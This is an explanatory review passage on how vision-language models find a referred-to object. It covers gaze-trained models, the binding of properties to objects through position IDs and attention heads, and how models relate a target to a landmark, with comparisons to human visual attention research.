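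Mondal and colleagues used these recordings to train a model called ART. After each word, ART receives the photograph and the phrase so far, and predicts zero or more fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. It learned several patterns that also occur in people. In one example, its predicted fixations stayed near the centre of the picture until the word "right" provided useful information. In another, it predicted fixations on several bags before the last words identified the correct one.

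The researchers also tested OFA, a VLM without gaze training. They gave it successively longer parts of each phrase and placed fixations at random inside the box it predicted. The table compares the models on two measures of similarity to human eye movements, one for the whole sequence of fixations and one for the areas people look at during each word.

| | Whole sequence | Areas per word |
|---|---|---|
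| Random fixations | 0.189 | 0.094 |
| OFA | 0.216 | 0.174 |
| ART | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| One person compared with another | 0.400 | 0.283 |

On the first measure, OFA's sequences scored barely better than random. But the researchers chose its number of fixations at random, which lowers that score regardless of how well OFA interprets the words. On the second measure, OFA scored about two-fifths of the way from random fixations to people. An ordinary VLM can therefore extract some of the relevant information from an incomplete phrase, even though it learned from complete ones.

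*Object Referring-Guided Scanpath Prediction with Perception-Enhanced Vision-Language Models* (Quan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that exceeds the human scores. It is built on a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and reached 0.407 on the whole sequence and 0.354 on the areas per word. These scores don't make it more human than a person, because the human score measures how similar different people's eye movements are. A model can beat that score by predicting what most people have in common and leaving out individual habits.

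These models learned from human gaze, so their resemblance to people is not evidence that VLMs develop human steps on their own. A more informative comparison by Quan and colleagues used a smaller, 1-billion-parameter VLM. They trained only the component that turns the VLM's states into fixations and did not adapt the VLM itself to gaze. The score for the whole sequence fell only from 0.389 to 0.382, still above ART's. The VLM's states at each word thus already contained much of the information needed to produce the fixations.

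However, this component works like a powerful probe, so the result is evidence that the VLM contains the information, not that it uses it. The component also receives the previous fixations, so it could learn some human viewing habits from those rather than from the VLM. And the VLM had extra training in outlining objects, which may have made their locations easier to read.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* compares a gaze-trained listener with an ordinary one more directly. The researchers trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that can answer by pointing, to predict at most one fixation for each word. On new examples, its last predicted fixation landed on the target 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for ART. They then used this model as a simulated listener to train another copy of Molmo to describe objects. For comparison, they used an ordinary Molmo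 as the listener and asked it to point at the object after each additional word.

The table shows how well people understood the resulting descriptions. One version of the training rewarded the speaker for each word that moved the listener's point closer to the target. The other rewarded it for the words up to the listener's first hit.

| Reward | Listener used in training | Average length | People found the target |
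|---|---|---|---|
| Moving closer | Gaze-trained | 4.0 words | 75.5% |
| Moving closer | Ordinary | 4.4 words | 73.9% |
| Up to the first hit | Gaze-trained | 4.2 words | 73.3% |
| Up to the first hit | Ordinary | 2.0 words | 66.8% |

Before this training, Molmo's descriptions averaged 15.4 words, and people found the target 75.2 per cent of the time. With the first reward, the ordinary listener was almost as useful as the gaze-trained one, so its responses to incomplete phrases must carry information about the target. With the second reward, the ordinary listener led to descriptions that were often too short for people to find the target. This is probably because it has to point somewhere after every word, and sometimes points to the target before the words have identified it. The gaze-trained listener can predict that no fixation will occur, much as a person can wait for the next word.

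## How models tie properties to objects

A person or a model has to connect "eight" with "clubs" to find the landmark in the card phrase. This is an example of binding, which means representing which properties belong to the same object. A table with an eight of clubs and a five of hearts has the same ranks and suits as a table with an eight of hearts and a five of clubs, so only binding distinguishes them. A model can detect that a picture contains red, blue, a square and a circle without representing that the square is red and the circle is blue.

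*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measured how much of this information an image model's output contains. Probes recovered 92.2 per cent of it from the full set of visual tokens, but only 48.5 per cent from the single token that summarises the image. CLIP's single summary vector may therefore lose pairings still available to the language model inside a VLM.

### The human account and its critics

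The best-known account of how people tie properties to objects is feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade set out in 1980. It holds that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation separately, each across the whole scene at once. Attention then selects one location at a time and joins the features there into an object. This would explain why adding items to a display slows the search for a bar that is both red and vertical, but not the search for one that differs from the rest in colour alone.

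The theory also predicts mistakes when people cannot attend to each object. In 1982, Treisman and Schmidt reported that people who briefly saw several coloured letters sometimes reported one letter in the colour of another, a mistake called an illusory conjunction. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) connects these errors with a more recent explanation by Frankland and others. If a system uses the same code for "red" for every red object, it can represent new combinations easily, but the codes for several objects can interfere when it processes them together. Attending to one object at a time avoids the interference.

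Critics dispute the sharp division between parallel and serial search. Duncan and Humphreys argued in 1989 that search becomes gradually harder as the distractors become more like the target and less like one another. In Wolfe's guided search model, features such as colour direct attention towards likely items, so people don't have to check them all. Response times can rise even if people don't check items one by one, because a parallel process with limited capacity can also slow down. Ashby and others attributed illusory conjunctions to people's imprecise perception of where each feature is. Location is central to both this explanation and Treisman's, but the claim in her theory that attention is strictly serial is more disputed.

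### Position IDs

Location also appears to link an object's features in VLMs. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL 7B pictures of six coloured shapes with a caption describing five of them, and had the model describe the sixth. The model's states at the caption's last token clustered by the sixth shape's location around layers 19 and 20, then by its colour and shape instead from about layer 23. The model seemed to work out the location first and then retrieve the properties.

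The researchers call the code for the place a position ID. It is independent of content, so the ID for the upper left is roughly the same whether that place holds a red square or a blue circle. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, an expanded version of the study, divide the process into three steps. In Qwen2-VL, they work as follows:

1. At the words "red square" in the caption, ID retrieval heads in layers 12 to 16 match the description with the image and fetch that object's position ID.
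2. At the last token, ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19 use the IDs of the objects already described to select the ID of the remaining one.
3. Feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27 use the selected ID to find the right visual tokens and copy the object's colour and shape from them.

The 2025 study tested the last step by asking for the colour of a named shape in a grid of four objects. For two places A and B, the researchers calculated the average difference between the keys of the visual tokens there, *D* = average(*k*_B − *k*_A). They then changed the keys in a new picture:

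*k*′_A = *k*_A + *D*,  *k*′_B = *k*_B − *D*.

This swaps the position IDs but not the values, which carry the colours. If the model uses position IDs, it should now answer a question about the object at A with the colour of the object at B. It did so in 93 to 99 per cent of cases when the researchers changed layers 21 to 28, and far less often when they changed only earlier layers.

The 2026 version extends the evidence to seven models and to realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. With the best settings the researchers tried, changing the position ID made every model name the other animal's colour in more than 79 per cent of cases for each of the three sets of heads.

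Assouel and colleagues also tested position IDs from the caption task in a second task, where models answered questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object. Adding the IDs to the models' activity raised accuracy in the five models that had room to improve. This shows that the two tasks share a code. It doesn't show that the models can work out the correct place from the relation, because the researchers supplied the ID of that place.

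### When objects share features

Position IDs become less accurate when many objects in a picture share colours and shapes, which is also when binding is hard. In 2025, Assouel and colleagues compared grids of such objects with grids of objects that had distinctive colours and shapes. With nine objects, accuracy on the caption task was 99 per cent for distinctive objects and 89 per cent for similar ones. With 16 objects, it was 79 and 59 per cent.

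To test whether weak position IDs cause these errors, the researchers replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with the average state from the easier pictures with the target in the same position. This raised accuracy on the harder pictures from 59 to 70 per cent with 16 objects, and from 89 to 94 per cent with nine. Supplying a clear position ID therefore recovered about half of the loss. The test does not show why the original ID was weak, because the replacement bypasses all the steps that produced it.

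Haputhanthri and colleagues found a likely source of the interference in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The model's representations of two objects were partly similar if the objects shared a colour or shape, as one would expect if it reuses the same code for "red" across objects. When it had to find a green T, for example, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts.

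### Five possible answers

Gandikota and colleagues traced in more detail how Qwen3-VL 8B gets from a named object to its properties. Their basic picture is a strip of four panels, each showing a shape with a letter inside. The question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model has to produce the letter directly after the colon.

The researchers copied activity from a source run into a target run with a different picture and question. This pair follows their design:

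| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Asks about | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | circle, K | square, L | heart, M | star, N | heart | M |
| Target | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star | A |

The letter that the target run produces after the copying indicates what kind of information the copied activity contained:

| Answer | Information in the copied activity |
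|---|---|
| A | Nothing that changes the answer |
| M | The source's finished answer |
| C | A pointer to panel 3, where the source's heart is |
| B | The request for a heart, which the model then finds in the target picture |
| D | The source's layout, where the star is in panel 4 |

A pointer is internal activity that encodes which image region holds the answer before the model has read the answer from it. The earlier example with two pictures of cards could distinguish a location from a finished answer. This design also distinguishes between the two pieces of information that determine the location, which are what to look for and where each shape is.

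When the researchers copied the colon's whole state, the answer stayed at the equivalent of A up to layer 20. It became C in layers 23 to 29 and M from layer 30. So the colon's state contains a place in earlier layers and a letter in later ones, the same order that Assouel and colleagues found with captions.

### Binding, relay and gaze heads

Three sets of attention heads carry out most of this process. The last column shows how often copying the stated activity made the target run give an answer from the source's panel, like C in the example. Copying the activity of random heads from the same layers did this in at most 0.1 per cent of cases.

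| Heads | Where they act | What they do | Activity copied | Answers from the source's panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | "star", layers 15–21 | Match the named shape to a region | Outputs | 85.9% |
| 16 relay heads | colon, mostly layers 19–23 | Carry the pointer from "star" to the colon | Values | 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads | colon, layers 19–34 | Use the pointer to read the letter | Queries | 74.0% |

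At "star", the model finds the shape's place by matching queries to keys. Copying the queries of eight heads changed which shape the model looked for, so it gave the letter in the target's own heart in 81.0 per cent of cases. Letting eight heads read the source's image keys changed the layout the model used in 83.1 per cent. Doing both moved the pointer in 95.0 per cent. The queries therefore carry what to look for, and the keys carry which shape is where. The same binding heads also found the place when the question named a colour instead of a shape.

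Gaze heads then retrieve the property itself. In a version with coloured shapes and questions in four languages, copying the gaze heads' outputs changed which shape the model named in 82.0 per cent of cases but never changed the language of the answer. Other heads and the last MLPs turn the retrieved concept into a word.

These results show that the heads can redirect the answer, but not that the model always needs them. Gandikota and colleagues also blocked parts of the route and counted how often the model still answered correctly:

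| What the researchers blocked | 2B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads' view of the image at the shape's name | 12.0% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Relay heads' access to the text at the colon | 3.0% | 7.8% | 100% |
| Gaze heads' view of the image at the colon | 25.5% | 88.2% | 100% |

The 8-billion-parameter model depends heavily on its relay heads but can often do without the other two sets. Tokens between "star" and the colon also read the letter from the image, which gives the model a second route when the gaze heads cannot read it. Blocking both routes left only 2.6 per cent of answers correct. The 32-billion-parameter model can work without any one of the three sets, so a description of these heads covers only one of its routes to the answer.

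### A cursor for lists

If several panels contain a star, the model lists all their letters, usually from left to right, so it has to keep track of which ones it has already given. Gandikota and colleagues found that it does this by recalculating its progress from the letters it has already written. If it instead passed a tally from letter to letter, it would soon run out of layers.

They compared three forms that this record could take. In the source run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4 of six. In the target run, it had written nothing, and the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers copied the state of the source's last comma into the target's colon:

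| Form of the record | Panel the target should answer from |
|---|---|
| A count: two letters done | 3, its third match |
| A set: panels 2 and 4 done | 1, its first match outside the set |
| A position: done up to panel 4 | 6, its first match after panel 4 |

At layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases. The researchers call this record of a position the cursor. A count appears earlier, in layers 13 to 18, where the model answered from panel 3 in 78 to 91 per cent of cases.

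The binding heads also help to set the cursor by connecting the last written letter with the panel it came from. To test this, the researchers made a second picture with that letter one panel further to the right. When they gave the binding heads the keys from this picture, the model skipped a panel in 84.2 per cent of cases, compared with none for random heads. When they blocked the comma's attention to the last letter, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8 per cent of cases.

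After each letter, the model takes the nearest unused matching panel, and it tends to choose panels to the right of the cursor. When only the third match had been written, the model continued with the fourth in 64.4 per cent of lists and went back to the second in 34.4 per cent.

The cursor is less clear in smaller models. The same test gave a result of 100 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, but only 53 per cent in the 4-billion model and 22 per cent in the 2-billion model. Three models from other families, InternVL3, Gemma 3 and Pixtral, also had a cursor, with results between 86 and 94 per cent.

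### Two sources of position information

A pointer is useful only if the image tokens contain information about where things are. Cui and colleagues tested whether the vision encoder or the language model supplies this information. Their pictures show three coloured squares, and the model must name the colour of the square on one side of the middle one.

Researchers trained probes to classify a square as left, middle or right from its visual tokens. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on new pictures. Their outputs were also consistent on the empty background. The areas above and below the left square were classified as "left", and the same held for the other two squares, so each position formed a vertical strip across the picture. When the squares were arranged vertically, the strips were horizontal.

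In Qwen2-VL 7B, the researchers swapped the position information of the left and right squares by copying tokens from another picture, keeping the colours the same. Copying only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but copying the whole strips made the model name the square on the opposite side.

To see what the language model could contribute alone, Cui and colleagues removed the position information from the encoder's output. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of a single square of the same colour in the middle, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100 to 60 per cent, still above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The language model had formed its own position codes in its middle layers, this time on the squares' tokens. The encoder is therefore the main source of position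 information, and the language model's own codes act as a backup.

Pixtral 12B is an exception. Its language model appears to construct the position information with little input from the encoder. Pixtral answered only 55 per cent of the questions about squares correctly.

The encoder represents both a square's absolute position in the picture and its position relative to the other squares, whereas the language model's own code is mostly relative. This agrees with the 2026 results from Assouel and colleagues, who found a clear preference for relative position in the Qwen models and a less clear one in the LLaVA models.

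The emphasis on background seems to conflict with another result from Assouel and colleagues. They redirected the model's answer by changing the position IDs in an object's own tokens, and concluded that the IDs are stored there. But they changed only the keys, in the layers where feature retrieval heads act, and made the change twice as strong as a simple exchange, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced whole token states and asked about relations between objects. The two results could both be right if an object's tokens contain its position and the background contains more copies of it, which usually outweigh a small change to the object's tokens.

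Other evidence suggests that information spreads widely. Gandikota and colleagues placed shapes on a blank canvas and hid all the visual tokens around one of them from the text that followed. The model still named the letter inside that shape every time. Even when they hid every visual token that was closer to that shape than to any other, it named the letter 84.2 per cent of the time. The encoder had evidently spread the letter's identity, as well as its position, to distant parts of the image.

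### Correcting errors in photographs

Cui and colleagues used the position probes to correct models' mistakes about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. One question, for example, was whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper, and a model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders. For each visual token, they added a multiple of the probes' position patterns to the encoder's output. This strengthens position information throughout the image without giving the model the objects' locations.

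The method corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL 2B's errors, compared with 13.1 per cent for random patterns. The first figure, which the paper rounds to "up to 55%", is an upper bound because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each picture. With one strength for all pictures, the method corrected 42.6 per cent of errors in Qwen2-VL 2B and about 27 per cent in both Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral 12B. When the researchers chose the strength using some failures and tested it on others, the method corrected between 22 and 38 per cent, depending on the model and direction.

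In Qwen2-VL 2B, a probe trained on left and right corrected 33 per cent of errors about above and below, almost as many as a probe trained on those relations. This suggests that the encoder partly uses a shared code for an object's place in an order. The practical benefit is small for better models such as Qwen3-VL 8B, which answered 434 of 440 of these questions correctly without help.

### How similar this is to human binding

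Location serves as an index in both feature integration theory and VLMs. In the theory, attention to a place joins the features found there. A VLM uses one property to find a place, then uses the place to find the object's other properties. Assouel and colleagues also compare position IDs with Pylyshyn's theory of visual indexes, in which people track objects through pointers that do not describe them. In terms of the grades of mirroring, the models have and use an intermediate result that resembles one in these theories.

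Models and people are less alike in how they compute the binding. On Treisman's account, people bind features by attending to objects one at a time. A VLM's encoder processes all the patches together, and its binding heads find every matching panel at once. In the list task, a probe on the comma's state identified which panels matched with 99.3 per cent accuracy by layer 21, before the model had written the remaining letters. The model then has to read the panels one by one because it writes one token at a time. If Treisman's critics are right that people also process many objects in parallel, the difference is smaller.

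Models can come closer to serial attention if they learn to point at objects. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo 7B as it wrote the coordinates of each object before answering. Its attention moved from object to object, although its training had not directly rewarded this. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the coordinates tended to change to match. Training other models to point also reduced binding errors, which fits the idea that handling objects one at a time prevents interference between them.

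The errors themselves are weaker evidence of similarity. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell et al., 2026) describes VLMs' failures with several objects as mirroring human limits such as the binding problem. Both people and models confuse objects that share features. But people typically experience illusory conjunctions when they have too little time or attention, whereas a VLM can make such errors with the whole picture available throughout. Any system that reuses codes for colours and shapes may face interference between objects, whatever procedure it follows.

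The stages can also occur in different parts of a model. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer that receives the question along with the image. It binds features in its middle layers, then identifies the object within the visual stream. In an ordinary VLM, the language model has to identify the object.

### Beyond small displays

Most of this evidence comes from pictures with two to sixteen simple objects, though some of it carries over well to other images. Gandikota and colleagues used strips of panels to find the binding heads, but the same heads moved the pointer in 97.5 per cent of cases on a blank canvas and 96.7 per cent when the shapes lay over photographs. Copying the heads' outputs at "star" was less reliable when the question was reworded as "Look at the star. What letter is written in it?", working only about half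 the time. Copying them at the later words of the question as well raised the result to 87 per cent, so the model had spread the matching over several tokens.

In photographs, the model still keeps track of which objects it has mentioned. When the researchers blocked the comma's access to the name of the object just listed, the model named that object again in 79.6 per cent of cases. But it no longer lists objects from left to right. It named the larger of two objects first in 70.8 per cent of pairs, so a cursor moving along a row only partly describes how the model selects the next object.

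The pointer is also harder to isolate in some model families. Copying the colon's state moved the pointer in 65.5 to 84.0 per cent of cases in four of the six models that Gandikota and colleagues compared, but in only 30.5 per cent for Gemma 3 and 38.5 per cent for Idefics3. A model with no information about the panel would reach 25 per cent by chance. These two models may spread the pointer over several tokens.

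Playing cards add a further difficulty because identifying one takes both a rank and a suit, whereas a single property identifies each panel in the questions about letters. If the landmark is the eight of clubs, and the ten of clubs and the eight of spades are also on the table, neither "eight" nor "clubs" is enough to find it. This kind of overlap weakened position IDs in the grids of coloured shapes, so a model's pointer to the eight of clubs should be less reliable in such a display than its pointer to the only star in a strip.

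## How models relate a target to a landmark

Understanding "the cup left of the book" seems to require a person or a model to find both objects, assign them the roles of target (the cup) and landmark (the book), and compare their positions. If *x* is horizontal position, the phrase fits when *x*(target) < *x*(landmark). Swapping the roles reverses the inequality, so "the book left of the cup" can't fit the same positions.

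Position IDs could supply the two locations, but they don't mark which object is the target. In most experiments, the prompt names both objects and the model has to identify the relation, as in "Is the cup to the left or right of the book?" With a referring expression, the model is given the relation and has to find the object, which may be a different process.

### How people judge a spatial relation

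People seem unable to take in many spatial relations at once. *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension* (Burigo and Knoeferle, 2015) describes a search experiment by Logan in which people looked for a plus above a dash. They found it faster when the other pairs used different symbols, such as a plus above a plus, than when the other pairs were reversed, with the dash above the plus. With reversed pairs, search time also grew with the number of pairs.

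One explanation is that people have to shift their attention between the objects. Yuan, Uttal and Franconeri (2016), in *Are Categorical Spatial Relations Encoded by Shifting Visual Attention between Objects?*, point out that attending to one place can reveal that it contains something green, but not whether the green object is above or below a red one. They propose that the direction of the shift supplies this information. If attention moves up and lands on a book, the book is the upper object. Each shift would reveal only one side of the relation, so "the book is above the stapler" and "the stapler is below the book" would depend on different shifts, although they are logically equivalent.

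Franconeri and others had already found such shifts of attention in people who kept their eyes still. Participants judged, for example, whether a magenta diamond was to the left of a green one, while electrodes recorded a brain signal that depends on which side a person attends to. The signal was negative between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the shapes appeared and positive by about 400, which suggests that attention had moved from one shape to the other.

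Yuan and colleagues then tested whether a shift favours the object it lands on. They showed 19 students two coloured circles, one above the other, for 250 milliseconds, which is long enough for one shift but rarely two. The students also had to remember four letters, to discourage them from putting the relation into words. Afterwards, they had to recall either a given circle's position (upper or lower) or which of two colours they had seen.

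When the students' gaze started between the circles, they remembered position better for the circle their attention typically moved to, but not colour, which fits the proposal. The result was less clear when their gaze started on one of the circles. They remembered that circle's colour much better, and position memory favoured the other circle only by comparison with colour memory. The students moved their eyes on only 59 per cent of trials, so the researchers had to infer the direction of attention on the rest.

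Researchers disagree about which way attention shifts when language is involved. In the Attentional Vector Sum model, an influential model of spatial terms, attention moves from the landmark to the target, so for "The box is above the sausage" it moves from the sausage to the box. But listeners tend to look at objects in the order a speaker mentions them, which here is from the box to the sausage.

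Burigo and Knoeferle compared these predictions in four eye-tracking experiments. In a typical scene, a box, a sausage and a walnut formed a column, and participants judged whether a sentence such as "The box is above the sausage" matched the picture. After "above", they mostly looked ahead to the sausage. They looked back from the sausage to the box only when they had extra time, and they were just as accurate when they didn't look back. When they did, however, the timing of that look correlated with the timing of their response.

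This doesn't rule out the landmark-to-target shift, because attention can move without the eyes, as it did in the experiment with the diamonds. The listeners had also heard the target's name first, so they could already have found the box. In the card task, listeners need the relation to choose between two fives, and the listener described earlier did look from the eight of clubs to the five below it. The direction of the shift may therefore depend on which object the listener still has to find.

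People also treat the two objects differently. *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision* argues that a relation such as "above" logically requires the two objects to have different roles. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that people check a sentence faster when a cue draws their attention to the object whose position the sentence describes.

### Swapping the objects and reversing the roles

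A model that finds two objects, assigns their roles and compares their positions should change its answer when either the positions or the roles change. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested ten VLMs on both changes. In an object swap, a cup and a book trade places in the picture and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the picture stays the same and the question becomes "Is the book to the left or right of the cup?" A model passes only if it answers both the original and changed versions correctly.

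The table gives results for four of the models on photographs of household objects from the What'sUp collection. The last column is the square of the accuracy, which is the expected score if errors on the two questions in a pair were independent.

| Model | Accuracy | Role reversal | Object swap | Accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B (Mistral) | 88.85% | 81.03% | 78.31% | 78.9% |
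| Pixtral 12B | 84.49% | 72.88% | 70.33% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.31% | 89.17% | 88.49% | 88.9% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 96.32% | 94.30% | 92.23% | 92.8% |

The drop from 88.85 to about 80 per cent for LLaVA looks worse than it is, because two correct answers are harder to get than one. The pattern of errors is more informative. Both questions in a role reversal are about the same photograph, so a model that had confused the cup's position with the book's should get both wrong. The published scores imply that LLaVA got both wrong in only about 3 per cent of pairs, and exactly one wrong in about 16 per cent. This suggests that most of its errors don't come from a consistent mistake about where the objects are.

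*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three smaller models. Between 64 and 93 per cent of the models' errors involved giving the same relation whichever object the question was about. A model may do this because it is biased towards the word "left", because it fails to connect the relation with the roles of target and landmark, or because it ignores the landmark and reports which half of the picture the target is in. In the last case, the model answers "left" to both questions if the cup and the book are both in the left half.

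The better models don't depend on this shortcut. Five of the ten VLMs that Song, Paperno and Gatt tested made no errors on artificial scenes, some of which had three shapes in a row. The middle shape is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other, so a model cannot work out the answer from that shape's position alone.

### From the picture to the words to the answer

To find out where models hold this information, Song, Paperno and Gatt used activation patching on LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 8B and Pixtral. The two scenes in each pair differed only in that two objects had traded places. The most effective place to copy from moved through the model:

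1. In early to middle layers, it was the visual tokens.
2. In middle layers, it was the words in the question that name the two objects.
3. In late layers, it was the last token, just before the answer.

When the researchers reversed the roles, copying the visual tokens had no effect, because the picture comes before the question and causal masking prevents visual tokens from attending to later text. Only copying the object words and, later, the last token made a difference.

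The object words therefore seem to receive the locations from the picture. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated this information by placing an object in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recording the model's internal state at the object's name in the question. They subtracted the object's average state over all 16 cells, then averaged the differences for each cell over many objects to get that cell's position ID.

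Kang and colleagues then added these IDs to object words in questions about photographs, choosing the IDs most likely to reverse each answer. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the correct relation and its opposite in a median of about 64 per cent of cases. Adding random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5 per cent, so disruption probably accounts for part of the effect.

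Song, Paperno and Gatt got a stronger result on artificial scenes by exchanging the position IDs of both object words. At the best layer, the exchange reversed the preference in 75.0 per cent of cases for LLaVA, 93.8 per cent for InternVL and 87.5 per cent for Pixtral. It also worked in 54 to 87 per cent of cases when the models received a text description of the scene instead of an image, so the same kind of code can hold a location described only in text.

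The researchers could also predict the relation from the two object words with a simple formula:

*m* = (*h*_target − *h*_landmark) · *v*.

Here each *h* is the state of an object word after subtracting the average for objects of that kind, and *v* is the direction in the model's activity that runs from "left" to "right". If the target, a cup, is at −1 along *v* and the landmark, a book, is at +1, then *m* is −2 and the cup is on the left. Swapping the target and landmark gives +2. The sign of *m* predicted the correct relation with high accuracy, so the states of the object words contain the information needed for the comparison. But the researchers compared the two positions by subtraction themselves, and the model could combine them in some other way.

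Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, confirmed that models normally rely on the words of the question for spatial relations. They ran Qwen3-VL 4B on two pictures with opposite answers and copied the states of the question's words from one run into the other at every layer, so that the words favoured one answer and the visual tokens the other. The model followed the words in 98.0 per cent of cases with artificial scenes and 91.4 per cent with photographs. When the model only had to name an object, it almost always followed the visual tokens.

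### A direction for roles

To answer a question about where one object is relative to another, a model must represent which object is the target as well as where both objects are. Song, Paperno and Gatt looked for information about the target by comparing the model's internal state at an object's name when the object was the target and when it was the landmark. They used two wordings: "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" and "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" The blue square is the target in both but comes first in one and second in the other, so averaging over both wordings separates an object's role from its place in the sentence.

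The difference between target and landmark states pointed in a similar direction across objects. To test whether the models use this role direction, the researchers subtracted it from the state at the target's name and added it to the state at the landmark's name, which should blur or reverse the roles. This weakened the models' preference for the correct answer more than random changes of the same size did, especially in early to middle layers.

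The opposite change, which strengthens the roles, made the models somewhat more consistent. The researchers estimated the direction on artificial scenes and applied it to photographs from What'sUp:

| Model | Role reversal before | Role reversal after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 70.6% | 73.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 96.1% | 96.6% |

(These scores differ from the earlier ones partly because they cover both wordings and only part of the collection.) Gains were larger for some text descriptions, up to 8.8 percentage points for the language model that Pixtral is based on.

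These results are good evidence that a role code exists and influences the answer. The evidence that models use it is weaker than for locations, because swapping position IDs usually reversed the answer, whereas the main test of the role direction measured only a change in preference. The small gains also suggest that a weak role signal explains only some of the errors on photographs, although adding one fixed vector at one layer may be too crude to fix the rest.

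### Relating objects without locating them precisely

A model might also skip the first requirement and judge a relation without finding both objects. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* by replacing an object's visual tokens with an average visual token that carried no information about the picture. The models then had to draw a box around each object and, separately, choose the relation from four options. The box scores average the success rates under three increasingly strict standards of overlap with the true box. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

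| Tokens replaced | Target box | Landmark box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and a one-token margin | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Landmark | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Landmark and a one-token margin | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw an accurate box around the target but almost always gave the right relation, so it doesn't need an accurate box to relate two objects. The researchers also tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose score stayed stable when tokens were removed. This shows very little, because the model scored 24.8 per cent with nothing removed, and guessing would give 25. The question format may explain the low score, since Song, Paperno and Gatt obtained 85 per cent from the same model on photographs from the same collection.

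The Qwen result doesn't show that the model can do without the objects' locations, because replacing an object's own tokens leaves the position information in the background intact. Widening the replaced region by one token in each direction reduced relation accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for the same number of random tokens, as expected if nearby tokens hold some of the location information. The replaced region might also reveal the location, since it is a patch of featureless tokens exactly where the object was. The researchers also removed only one object at a time, so the model still had the other object's tokens.

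Blocking access to the objects' tokens had a larger effect than replacing their content. When Liu and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to these positions in every layer, relation accuracy fell more than when they blocked random positions. Replacement may have had less effect because a replaced token can still pick up information from its neighbours in later layers and pass it on to the question, whereas a blocked token cannot pass anything on.

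Backup routes can also hide the effect of removing part of a model's computation, as Salazar and colleagues showed with object naming. Patching had shown that the last token normally gets the object's name directly from the visual tokens. But blocking that route didn't change accuracy, because the model could get the same information through the words of the question.

Liu and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that models need the objects' rough locations but not their exact boundaries. Other results from their study fit this. In Qwen, a probe read the position of visual tokens best at about layer 10, while the correct relation began to emerge only after layer 19. Only two of the ten attention heads that mattered most for drawing boxes were also among the ten that mattered most for relations. But disabling the heads for boxes also made the model much worse at identifying relations, so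 the two tasks share some early processing.

### Where left and right come from

A VLM could tell left from right using the content of the patches, the position codes in the vision encoder, or the position and order of the visual tokens in the language model. Flipping a photograph changes all three. Cui, Yang and colleagues kept the image unchanged and reversed only the column numbers in the encoder's position codes. If the grid has 24 columns numbered from 0 to 23, a cup in column 4 gets the code for column 19, and a book in column 16 gets the code for column 7. The cup is still on the left of the picture, but its code now places it to the right of the book.

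In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Qwen3-VL 4B and InternVL3 2B, this produced the same answer as a real flip on 84 to 93 per cent of 383 left–right questions. The models' original answers matched their answers after a real flip on only 6 to 20 per cent. Reversing the position numbers in the language model changed at most 2.8 per cent of the answers that had correctly followed a real flip. This part of the test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model barely distinguishes neighbouring columns, but much stronger for InternVL3.

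Some of these changes could come from disruption, since any changed answer to a two-option question must be the other option. The researchers therefore also tried random rearrangements of the codes. Those that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than those that preserved it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. But the order-preserving ones still changed 17 to 44 per cent of answers, so disruption plays a part.

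Shifting all the codes by half the width of the picture, with those at the edge wrapping round, changed roughly 80 per cent of the answers, about as many as some of the reversals did. But the shift can also reverse the order of the objects, which weakens this result as evidence against the account. In the example, it gives the cup column 16 and the book column 4, which reverses their order. It also moves the cup to the other half of the picture, and the experiment cannot show which of these two changes the model responds to.

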